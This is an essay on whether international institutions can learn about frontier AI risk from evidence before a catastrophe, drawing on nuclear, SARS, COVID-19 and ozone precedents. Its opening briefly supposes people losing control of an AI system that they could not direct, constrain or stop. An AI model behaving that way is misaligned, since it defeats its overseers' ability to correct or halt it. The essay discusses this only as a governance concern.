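# How international institutions might learn about frontier AI risk before a catastrophe

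## What it means for an international institution to learn

International institutions are the organisations, treaties and regular meetings through which states handle problems that cross their borders. Since 2023 governments have created several for artificial intelligence (AI) and have given older ones some of the work. Much of that work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many researchers and officials fear that they could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm too great for a society or the world to readily absorb or reverse. Someone might use a frontier system to design a biological weapon or to attack power grids. People might also lose control of an AI system, meaning that they could not reliably direct, constrain or stop it.

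International safety rules have usually followed harm. Governments wrote the first convention on the safety of life at sea in 1914, two years after the Titanic sank. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, call nuclear governance a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope that policymakers will regulate AI without going through anything similar. Repairing the rules after each accident works tolerably well at sea, where later ships sail under better ones, but it works badly if nobody can undo the first accident. Some organisation theorists recommend deliberately taking small losses to learn from them, but Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, points out that managers can do this more easily than statesmen who face threats to national security.

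States could instead change their beliefs and rules in response to evidence short of a disaster, such as laboratory tests, expert assessments, smaller failures, and near misses (events that could have become disasters but did not). Whether multilateral bodies ever do this depends partly on what counts as learning, which political scientists have debated for about forty years.

### Changing the means and changing the goals

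The most durable distinction in that argument is between simple and complex learning. Joseph Nye, then a professor of government at Harvard, drew it in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). In simple learning, new information changes the means but not the goals. In complex learning, people see that their goals conflict, and they change the goals or their order of priority. Nye used the distinction to compare how much the two superpowers had learned in five areas of their nuclear relationship.

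Suppose a government wants its AI companies to lead the world and its public to be safe. Demanding more tests in response to alarming results would be simple learning. The learning would be complex if the government concluded that the race for the lead makes AI systems unsafe, and gave up some of its lead.

*When Knowledge Is Power* (Haas, 1991) defines learning more strictly. Ernst Haas, who studied international organisations at Berkeley, reserved the word for something close to Nye's complex kind and called the rest adaptation. An organisation adapts when its members add new activities or drop old ones without examining the underlying theory of cause and effect. It can even add new purposes this way, without anyone checking whether they fit with the old ones. It learns when its members question the theory and their own values and redefine what the organisation is for.

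For Haas, the new purpose must also rest on what he called consensual knowledge, an account of causes that the interested parties generally accept and that stays open to constant challenge. This knowledge comes from an epistemic community, a network of experts who share causal beliefs and whose advice shapes policy in several countries.

Haas's main example is the World Bank. In 1945 the bank's problem was how to rebuild Europe quickly. By 1955 it was how to spur industry in developing countries, and by 1975 how to end poverty there. A bank could take on new tasks like these without learning. Haas counted the sequence as learning if a theory of development connected the purposes and each became a means to the next, so that infrastructure served industrial growth and growth served the reduction of poverty. He judged that the bank had come to fit this pattern. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and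 scientific organisation, by contrast, never had a coherent programme to revise.

Haas took an example from the political scientist Karl Deutsch that is closer to the dangers of AI. A country programmes an automated battery to shoot down incoming missiles. Someone realises that the battery might set off an unwanted war, so the country subordinates it to a model of how crises escalate. If that proves too difficult, the country aims to prevent war altogether, which requires a better understanding of human conflict. At each step, the country keeps its earlier purpose as a means to a larger one.

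Haas found learning far less common than adaptation, and Haas and Haas (1995) wrote in *Learning to Learn* that "Learning is rare." They did not consider adaptation inferior, though. People who are disappointed with their organisation typically change its means first and examine its ends closely only if that fails.

Nye's wider use of "learning" is probably more practical for AI. A duty to report accidents, or an agreed test before release, might prevent a catastrophe even if no government changed its goals. Haas would call both adaptation, but it makes more sense to count them as simple learning.

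### Who does the learning

Institutions have no minds, and scholars disagree about who or what learns when an institution does. Levy starts from individuals, who observe and interpret experience. In his account, an organisation learns when these people deliberately improve its routines. Haas agreed that a lesson one official learns need not spread to the whole unit, but he thought the learners were clusters of bureaucratic units inside governments and secretariats, between the individual and the state. He used "an international organisation has learned" as shorthand for national delegates and staff, working together on a problem, having agreed on a new way of understanding it. Levitt and March (1988), two Stanford scholars of organisations, focused more on how lessons outlast the people who learned them. Organisations turn their inferences from history into routines, which continue to guide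 behaviour after the staff has turned over.

These positions are closer than the dispute makes them sound. In all of them people draw the lessons, and the disagreement is about what has to happen next. Levy puts more weight than Haas on building the lesson into the institution. For AI that emphasis seems right, because a lesson that leaves with one minister or one envoy will not be there when somebody needs it. Institutional learning, then, is a change in an institution's shared beliefs or rules that evidence or experience causes and that outlasts the people who first drew the lesson. (Haas and Haas use the phrase more broadly, for the process by which states and other actors take in what an international organisation has learned.)

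Lessons that individuals learn can fail to reach their institution for ordinary reasons. Levy cites the political scientist Lloyd Etheredge on the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to Etheredge, the US government did not learn from the invasion partly because subordinates put themselves at risk by telling the truth.

An international body faces the further difficulty that several governments have to draw the same lesson. *The importance of international learning* (Knopf, 2003) criticised research for treating learning mostly as a matter of foreign policy and so missing much of its importance. The mobilisation of India and Pakistan against each other in 2001 and 2002 supports that criticism. According to *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014), India concluded that a long mobilisation could force changes in Pakistani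 policy. Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation, together with its nuclear weapons, had deterred India. Each government exaggerated what it had learned, and the two lessons, if anything, made the next crisis more dangerous.

Learning can also include drawing the wrong lesson. Khan and Jacobs remark that developing battlefield nuclear weapons might count as the correct lesson for a Pakistani planner with a tactical problem, but the wrong one for anyone concerned with stability between Pakistan and India. Haas distrusted definitions that equate learning with correcting errors, because observers always treat their own opinion as the correct one. Levy included wrong lessons because he wanted to explain why policies change, and wrong lessons change them too. American presidents from Truman in Korea to George Bush in the Persian Gulf invoked the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and Levy thinks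 such lessons often sway policy far more than the evidence warrants. A multilateral body could learn something false about AI in the same way.

### A three-part test

From the outside, a change in who holds power can look exactly like learning. For example, within about five years of Mikhail Gorbachev becoming Soviet leader in 1985, Moscow had given up control of Eastern Europe and signed a treaty that obliged it to halve its conventional forces there and in the western Soviet Union. Doğan's *Explaining the Long Peace* attributes these changes to learning, and says that networks of Eastern and Western scientists who had exchanged ideas on arms control played a large part.

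But those networks went back to the late 1950s, so their arguments had been available for more than twenty-five years, and by Doğan's own account Gorbachev's arrival gave the scientists access to the leadership. We can't tell from the treaty whether Gorbachev, who had few fixed views on security, changed his mind in office as he listened to experts and watched old policies fail, or whether the Soviet system had simply promoted a man who disagreed with his predecessors.

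Three questions help to separate such cases:

1. Did the institution's stated beliefs change?
2. Did its binding rules, or the rules that its members follow in practice, change?
3. Did evidence or experience cause the change?

They apply as well to the nuclear treaties of the 1960s as to the response to the AI incidents of 2026.

Stated beliefs are those that members have endorsed in a resolution, an agreed report or a communiqué. A speech by one minister is not enough. Rules include treaties, binding decisions and practices that states follow without any legal duty, such as warning each other of a dangerous failure. Beliefs can change without any change in the rules, as when governments sign a declaration about the risks of AI and carry on as before. States may also accept a new rule as part of a bargain over something else, without changing their beliefs.

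Cause is by far the hardest of the three to establish. At a minimum, the information must arrive before the change, and the people who made the change must have known about it. It helps if records of their debates show that the evidence changed someone's position, because officials also cite research to justify decisions they have already made. A rival explanation, such as an election or a new balance of power, should fit the timing less well. In the Soviet case, beliefs and rules clearly changed, but the rival explanation fits the timing very well, so the question of cause remains open.

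Power can play a part in this kind of learning. In the late 1960s the World Bank moved from financing infrastructure, on the theory that the benefits would trickle down, to meeting the basic needs of poor people directly. Economists had come to doubt the old theory and believed they had better techniques. The donor countries that dominated the bank accepted the new knowledge, which also suited their interest in more effective lending. Many borrowers opposed the change, but the donors prevailed. Haas saw no need to choose between knowledge and power as the explanation, since the donors used their power to act on knowledge they had accepted.

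Haas and Haas concluded that experts' ideas take hold in an international organisation only when a coalition of its most powerful members adopts them. Evidence therefore influenced the organisation only if those members would have acted differently without it.

### The bodies that would have to learn about AI

No single organisation governs frontier AI. The newest one involved is the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, which the General Assembly established on 26 August 2025. It is an assessment body, which means it reviews the science for governments but does not make rules. According to its website, the panel held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026 and set the launch of its preliminary report for 1 July. The other organisations differ widely in what they can do.

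| Body | What it can do | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Review the evidence and report on it to all governments | Any rule |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum | Bring governments, companies and researchers together to discuss policy | Binding commitments |
| UN Security Council | Bind every UN member and impose sanctions | Anything that one of its five permanent members vetoes |
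| National AI safety and security institutes, and their network | Test models, sometimes before release, and share methods | In most countries, whether a company may release a model |
| OECD, a club of mostly wealthy states | Agree definitions, principles and formats for reporting | Law for its members, or anything for China, which does not belong |
| AI summits, held since 2023 | Obtain declarations from leaders and pledges from companies | Enforcement |
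| Two-state channels, above all between the United States and China | Commit the states with most of the computing power | Duties for anyone else |

The bodies closest to the evidence have the least authority over rules. The institutes and the panel can find out that a system is dangerous, but only governments can forbid it, and the Security Council, the only UN organ that can compel governments, needs the consent of both the United States and China. So beliefs and rules will normally change in different institutions, months or years apart, and someone has to pass the findings from one to the other.

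International organisations also have little independence from the states around them. Haas observed that their clients are both their masters and their paymasters, so the main impulses to learn come from outside. He speculated that these impulses succeed only when officials have a political incentive to rethink a problem, usable knowledge already exists, and the issue is prominent and in crisis. If he is right, a panel that prepares this knowledge before a crisis does something necessary for learning, though perhaps not sufficient.

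### The nuclear comparison and its limits

People who want an international body for AI usually cite a nuclear precedent. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent when he spoke to the US Senate in May 2023. The agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects plants to check that states do not divert material into weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also suggested an equivalent for AI. The nuclear record is also useful for studying how institutions learn, because it covers eighty years and includes two destroyed cities, several near misses and a great deal of negotiation. But nuclear technology differs from AI in ways that affect what anyone can learn and how fast.

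One difference is that nuclear weapons need materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, while AI is mostly software. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stress that these materials give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect even the smallest traces. Klyman and Piliero see a partial counterpart in the advanced chips that developers need for training, since the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. A regime could use the chips to limit who builds the largest models, but it could do little about a model that a developer has already released openly, because anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards with cheap further training. Finding traces of enriched uranium in the wrong place also settles a dispute, which a worrying test of a model's behaviour seldom does.

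Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military uses, which AI lacks. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, doubts that the nuclear line is so hard. She points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line ran, and that states settled it through long political and technical negotiation. She seems to be right, and this makes the comparison with AI somewhat more useful than its critics allow, because the founders of the nuclear order did not begin with clear categories either.

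Who owns the technology matters at least as much. States held the risky nuclear technologies of the 1950s, whereas firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. Nuclear powers hid their accidents from one another, but each negotiating government at least had access to its own secrets. Evidence about a frontier AI system starts out inside a company, which may have commercial reasons to withhold it, and has to reach a national government before it can reach an international body.

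After August 1945, nobody needed a scientific panel to establish that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. By contrast, in June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and in 2024 Klyman and Piliero listed among the differences between AI and nuclear weapons that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. AI systems have advanced a great deal since, but experts and governments still dispute the size of the danger.

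Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the nuclear order had an advantage AI lacks, a shock that taught everyone the same lesson at once. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading, and it took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he wanted to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons, but he also wanted to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks and to draw public attention away from the bomb. States ended up with the instruments they would agree to, which were not the most foolproof available.

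## The view that only a shock changes international rules

Many people who work on AI policy believe that governments will accept serious international limits only after something has gone badly wrong. On this view, all important institutional learning is crisis-driven, or set off by a disaster or an acute scare. Röhrlich's account of the IAEA, which involved a decade of bargaining after the war, suggests that this is too simple. Still, decades of research, mostly on American politics, support the view, and an American oil spill illustrates it well.

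For about fourteen years before 1989, the US Congress argued over who should pay when a tanker spills oil. Most members rarely had reason to think about tankers, but the oil and shipping companies thought about them constantly and preferred the existing limits on their liability. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and pictures of oil-covered birds and otters filled the news. Defending the old limits became embarrassing. Congress already had bills from the earlier debates, and in August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on new tankers. Two years later the members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping body, adopted a double-hull rule of their own.

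On this view, governments can attend to only a few problems at a time and leave the rest to specialists and interested firms. Those who gain from the existing rules defend them, which is easy while nobody else is watching. A visible harm draws in outsiders and shifts the blame onto the defenders, who then have to explain themselves. But attention soon moves elsewhere, so a proposal already drafted has a much better chance than one that still has to be written.

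### Where the theory comes from

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people who have promoted a proposal for years hurry to present it as the solution to a current problem. Disasters can open a window, but so can elections. Kingdon also thought that a disaster rarely put a subject on the agenda by itself and more often strengthened a worry that people already had.

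Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines what the press and Congress did after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. Earthquakes led Congress to discuss how to reduce future damage, because seismologists and engineers had organised themselves and had proposals to make. Hurricanes had fewer such advocates, and Congress mostly discussed relief money. Experts can also know about a risk without anyone acting on it. In Birkland's later *Lessons of Disaster*, for example, professionals were well aware of the earthquake threat outside California, but the public rated it much lower.

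Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced decades of press coverage and congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking for *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change, and called the pattern punctuated equilibrium, after an idea in evolutionary biology. During the stable periods, a small group of insiders controls both a policy and its public image. A burst comes when critics change that image and take the issue to a committee, court or agency that the insiders do not control. Baumgartner and Jones later found a similar pattern in US federal budgets, with many tiny changes and a few enormous ones.

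However, a burst can start without a disaster. American critics of nuclear power had damaged its image and found new forums years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. So this research supports the claims that rules change in bursts and that a disaster can start one, but not the claim that only a disaster can. It also covers only one country. An international rule needs several governments to be open to change at about the same time. That makes a shock more useful than it is for domestic rules, since few other things get the attention of Washington and Beijing in the same week, but also less reliable.

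### Preparing for an AI crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this argument as it applies to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They blame the lack of binding international rules on the political economy of AI rather than a lack of foresight. The United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty because it could regulate them at home if it chose. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Middle powers mostly want access to the technology. Regulators are also poor compared with the companies. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which by their estimate is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. They think better summits would not help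 much. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) had already predicted that the Delhi summit in February would be too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement.

Wilkinson and colleagues also complain that governments disagree over basic facts about AI, that diplomats are largely unaware of its implications, and that the consequences of failing to govern it are poorly understood. These failures of knowledge complicate the diagnosis because they might be fixed without a crisis.

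The paper describes several kinds of crisis. Someone might misuse AI to engineer a pathogen, or to topple a government with propaganda, deepfakes of leaders and cyberattacks. An autonomous weapon might pick the wrong target and start a conflict. If the main AI providers failed at the same time, banks, hospitals and food distribution could all stop. According to the paper, such events are likely to set off others, as when a cyberattack causes a market panic.

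They compare three crises to find out which kinds lead to lasting rules. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies suffered at once, economists understood roughly how the damage spread, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board and agreed Basel III, a stricter standard for bank capital. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and locked British hospitals out of their records. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally because no international body had jurisdiction. They treat COVID-19 as the example of failure, because states disputed the origin of the virus, politicised expertise and blamed each other.

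By these criteria, the AI crises that people fear most are among the least likely to produce good rules. An engineered epidemic or a loss of control at one company would probably have a disputed cause and a country to blame. A software failure that froze banks everywhere would be much more likely to lead to good rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues want states to prepare anyway. Diplomats would draft treaties in advance, in modules that fit different emergencies, with agreed red lines for unacceptable risks. National AI safety institutes would get money and a formal role in a crisis. Governments would agree beforehand on which conditions automatically activate emergency powers, and courts would keep those powers in check. Companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems and share more of what they know about failures. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend hotlines between capitals,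 joint exercises and cross-border teams of technical experts, starting among allies. They call this approach second-best and would prefer governments to reach agreement before a crisis, but they do not expect that to happen.

### The health regulations before and after SARS

Public health offers a better test of this view than most fields, because the proposals made before the shock survive. In the 1990s, the International Health Regulations, which bind the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO could use only the information that governments chose to give it, and some governments kept quiet about outbreaks because reports could damage their trade. India lost an estimated $1.7 billion in 1994, when other countries overreacted to an outbreak of plague.

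In May 1995 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members vote, called for a revision of the regulations. The work went slowly, only partly because of politics. The experts first wanted countries to report syndromes, or patterns of symptoms, instead of named diseases. They began testing this in 21 countries in October 1997 and gave up in March 1999. A strengthened team then developed new concepts. WHO's *Global Crises* (2000) set them out in December of that year, and a later version, WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), refined them. As of May 2002 no text of the new regulations existed, but WHO planned to send its members a first draft at the end of the year.

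Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. The International Health Regulations then in force did not oblige China to report it, and the World Health Organization issued its global alert only in March 2003. The disease reached more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people before health workers contained it that summer. In May 2005 the World Health Assembly adopted the new regulations.

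| | Proposals of December 2000 | Proposals of May 2002 | Regulations of 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states report | Listed diseases and any urgent international risk | Any "public health emergency of international concern" | Any event that may be such an emergency |
| How they decide | Nine draft criteria | Four criteria | The same four |
| Unofficial reports | WHO may use them, and states must answer its questions | The same | The same, with 24 hours to answer |
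| Time limit for notifying WHO | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 24 hours after the state's assessment |

Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, describe states' duty to notify WHO of health events. National officials have 48 hours to assess an event. They ask whether its effects on health are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state has 24 hours to notify WHO. A single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires notification. British researchers applied a 2004 draft of the test to 30 events from the previous year. It picked out 12, including all those they considered potential emergencies.

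Once WHO is notified of an event, its director-general consults the affected state and a committee of outside experts, then decides whether to declare an emergency. The state can object but has no veto. After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues recommendations, for instance on travel, but states may legally ignore them.

Most of the revision's content, then, came before SARS, and the outbreak mainly led countries to vote for it. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, a review written ten years later, says SARS added to the urgency of finishing the revision. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* goes further, describing the Assembly as "pushed into action". David Heymann, who directed WHO's work on communicable diseases during the outbreak, recalled at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that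 work on the revision intensified in 2004. These are specialists' later judgements, not records of how delegates decided, but the timing is consistent with them.

SARS did shape some details. It is one of the diseases that states must always report. WHO relied on unofficial reports during the outbreak, and the Assembly endorsed this in May 2003, which made that practice harder to remove from the final text. The fixed time limits may also be partly a response to China's months of near silence.

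The case passes the three-part test. Beliefs changed first. Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, writes that the old regulations already seemed inadequate by the 1990s, and in 2001 the Assembly formally supported the revision. The binding rules changed in 2005. Experience caused the change in two stages, as the failures of the 1990s shaped the design of the new rules and SARS hastened their adoption. Without SARS, the members would probably have adopted something similar, but later and perhaps in a weaker form.

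The 1995 call was arguably itself a reaction to shocks, since it came months after the plague outbreak in India and in the same month as news of Ebola in Zaire. But neither outbreak did much harm outside the country where it began. If outbreaks of that size count as shocks, the claim that only a shock changes rules means little more than that people change rules after noticing a problem.

### COVID-19 and the unfinished agreement

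If the size of a shock determined how much international rules change, COVID-19 should have changed them far more than SARS did. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. In 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". On 20 May 2025 it adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding.

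The agreement does not yet bind anyone. Before states can sign it, they must settle an annex under which countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September they were still discussing what a "pathogen with pandemic potential" is and which laboratories should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. But one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). By mid-November,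 the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes was reporting considerable progress on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

SARS was a much smaller outbreak than COVID-19 but led to binding rules sooner, probably in part because WHO had already spent years on its proposals when SARS arrived. The negotiators of the pandemic agreement had no comparable text to start from. Their subject is also harder. Every country gains from hearing early about an outbreak elsewhere, but a rule on who gets vaccines sets countries with large drug companies against countries without them. COVID-19 made that conflict more visible but did not make it easier to settle.

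### Is a shock necessary, or enough?

"Only a shock changes rules" can mean that rules reliably change after a shock, or that they never change without one. Few people defend the first claim, and the history of disease control is strong evidence against it. Cholera overran Europe between 1830 and 1847, and governments held the first International Sanitary Conference in Paris in 1851. By the end of the century they had held ten conferences and negotiated eight conventions, most of which never came into force. *An Awkward Fit*, a history of international health politics, links the progress around 1900 to the rise of germ theory and a shared concern about trade. Epidemics did more to change the rules once there was agreement about what caused them. Ebola killed over 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, but WHO's members did not change the notification rules.

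It is harder to establish whether a shock is necessary, because of how people choose their examples. Someone who starts from a successful reform and looks back for a crisis will nearly always find one. This method leaves out crises that produced no reform, and reforms that nobody connects with a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the first omission by including COVID-19 as a failure. But all three of their cases begin with a crisis, so the comparison can't show that reform needs one. The 2016 amendment to the ozone agreements, their own example of a treaty text that diplomats had ready in advance, passed without a disaster.

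Birkland's method deals better with selection bias, because he began with disasters and recorded what followed, including cases where nothing changed. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, conclude that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields. This is a reason not to expect a standard response to an AI disaster, but it does not show what would happen without a disaster.

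Defenders of the shock view can reasonably reply that AI is a harder case than ozone or outbreak reporting. Limits on frontier AI would fall on the two most powerful states and some of the richest companies in the world, so quiet reforms in other fields are weak evidence about AI. Wilkinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that rapid progress may need a crisis, and they allow for limited coordination in narrow fields. This version is plausible, but it is also much harder to refute.

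Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, rejects the premise of deadlock. He sees a distributed form of governance already emerging, as varied forums align on using AI for shared problems without uniform regulation. He may well be right about those forums, but sharing applications of AI does not restrain frontier developers, and Chatham House's authors think such restraint is blocked.

A crisis may also produce bad rules. socialcyber.co's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), a summary of an executive workshop held in July, warns that crisis conditions can erode accountability and make poorly considered decisions more likely. The trade restrictions on India in 1994 were a costly example. Kingdon's research suggests that if advocates attach finished proposals to whatever problem is in the news, the new rules will reflect who was ready more than what went wrong. A government that wanted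 more control over online speech, for example, could present it as the answer to an AI-assisted cyberattack. After 2008, advanced economies wrote much of the new financial regulation, and poorer countries that had also suffered had little say in it.

The usual reply is that this view supports preparing for a shock rather than doing nothing. The history of the health regulations partly supports that reply. WHO's team had consulted dozens of countries on its concepts before SARS, dropped the syndrome idea when it failed in trials, and cut nine criteria to four. Specialists had therefore been criticising the proposals for years by the time delegates voted in 2005. But such preparation is easier when people know roughly what the next emergency will look like, and they know much less about AI than epidemiologists did about infectious disease.

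For frontier AI, the shock could itself be the catastrophe. The argument depends on an event frightening enough to move Washington and Beijing, yet small enough that both can still negotiate afterwards. SARS was such an event for public health, largely by luck. Wilkinson and colleagues would answer that they do not recommend waiting for a disaster, and that treaty drafts, hotlines and stronger institutes would be just as useful if governments agreed sooner. That is true, and it is a good reason to put the drafts to governments now, even if most refuse at first.

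## The view that institutions can learn gradually from evidence

The 2016 amendment to the ozone agreements was the fifth since 1987, and governments made all five without waiting for a disaster. In gradual learning, beliefs or rules change through the buildup of research, reporting and repeated talks, not in response to a single event. People who think international institutions can learn this way argue that experts can convince governments of a danger before the harm occurs, and that rules can follow, though they accept that shocks speed up the process. If they are right, states could agree to limit frontier AI before anyone gets hurt.

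### How experts change what governments want

Governments that face a new technical problem often don't know what they want. An official who doesn't know whether a spray-can propellant destroys ozone can't tell whether limiting it would help or hurt the country. Peter Haas (Ernst Haas's son and his coauthor on *Learning to Learn*) built a theory on this uncertainty in *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He thought states could learn to want something new, a possibility ignored by many scholars, who explained cooperation by the distribution of power. He also thought that whoever explained the problem to officials would influence what they came to want.

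He counts a network of professionals as an epistemic community only if its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. They can come from different disciplines. A lobby usually has the values and the aim but not the standards of evidence, so officials in a rival country have less reason to believe it.

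The process starts when officials cannot foresee the effects of a policy and depend on what other states do. They ask specialists how the problem works. Specialists in different countries who read the same research and attend the same meetings tend to give similar answers, and some take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where they keep giving advice after public attention fades. Specialists also produce measurements that all sides accept, as Eastern and Western scientists tried to do in Geneva in 1958, when they met to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Negotiators can then argue about who should bear the costs instead of whether the problem exists. Haas thought cooperation built this way could survive changes in the balance of power.

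Haas's contributors looked for experts' influence by comparing policymakers in one country over time, and by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. This is better than picking a successful treaty and looking for scientists behind it. But Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists in single cases. So there is good evidence that the process can work, but much less evidence about how often it fails.

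In the same special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who planned the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. Haas accepted that international power strongly limits what experts can achieve. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to frontier AI, which is now at the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China.

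AI researchers also only partly fit Haas's definition. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, points out that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings. It can mean research on making systems pursue the intended goals, testing dangerous capabilities, making products reliable, or designing institutions to govern developers. People who use the term differently will struggle to give governments in several countries the same advice.

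### How American ideas about arms control reached Moscow

Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control is the closest precedent in the special issue because it concerns a catastrophe that had not happened, a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that because no leader had experienced such a war, leaders took their expectations of it, and of how to control it, from theories and abstract models. An American epistemic community of strategists and scientists supplied these theories and models.

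One of its main ideas was that missile defences could make war more likely. If one country can shield its cities, its rival may fear losing the ability to retaliate. The rival then builds more missiles, and in a crisis it may be tempted to fire them early. The idea was hard to accept because a weapon that only shoots down other weapons seems harmless.

American scientists put the argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, later helped persuade the Soviet government. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted each side to two small defensive sites.

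The stated beliefs and the rules both changed, and the treaty's preamble states that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms. The cause is less certain. In June 1967, three years after the scientists' conversations, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the American argument at a summit in New Jersey. In 1969 the United States decided to build a missile defence, which gave Moscow a self-interested reason to want limits. The Soviet scientists may also not have spoken freely. The physicist Andrei Sakharov complained in 1982 that Soviet delegates to the Pugwash conferences, where many such conversations took place, behaved like disciplined officials.

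The scientists probably gave the Soviet government a reason it could use once its interests had shifted. This is a smaller role than Adler gives them, but it still matters because, without a shared theory, Moscow might have answered the American defences by building bigger ones.

### The ozone agreements

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them up and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had suggested a year earlier that chlorine there would go on destroying ozone for decades. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and can cause cancer, so together the two ideas implied a danger to people everywhere, although nobody had observed any harm.

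The theory caused a fierce argument, and no international rule followed for a decade. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research and monitoring but did not limit any chemical. At the last moment, the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay drawing on the memoir of the chief American negotiator, the resolution authorised the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks and aim for a binding protocol in 1987. UNEP was first to hold a workshop on what affects the ozone layer and what controls would cost. European industry opposed the resolution, and many governments were unenthusiastic.

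Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring, to about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Richard Benedick, the American negotiator, told a US Senate committee in 2005 that the British team had hesitated to publish such an extraordinary result, and that the software of American and Japanese satellites had rejected similar readings as errors (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

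Meanwhile about 150 scientists from several countries had been preparing a joint assessment of the stratosphere, nearly 1,100 pages long. Benedick considers an agreed body of data like this the precondition for a deal. The European Community, then with twelve members, was the main opponent of controls and relied heavily on figures from a few chemical companies. The Americans once came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer.

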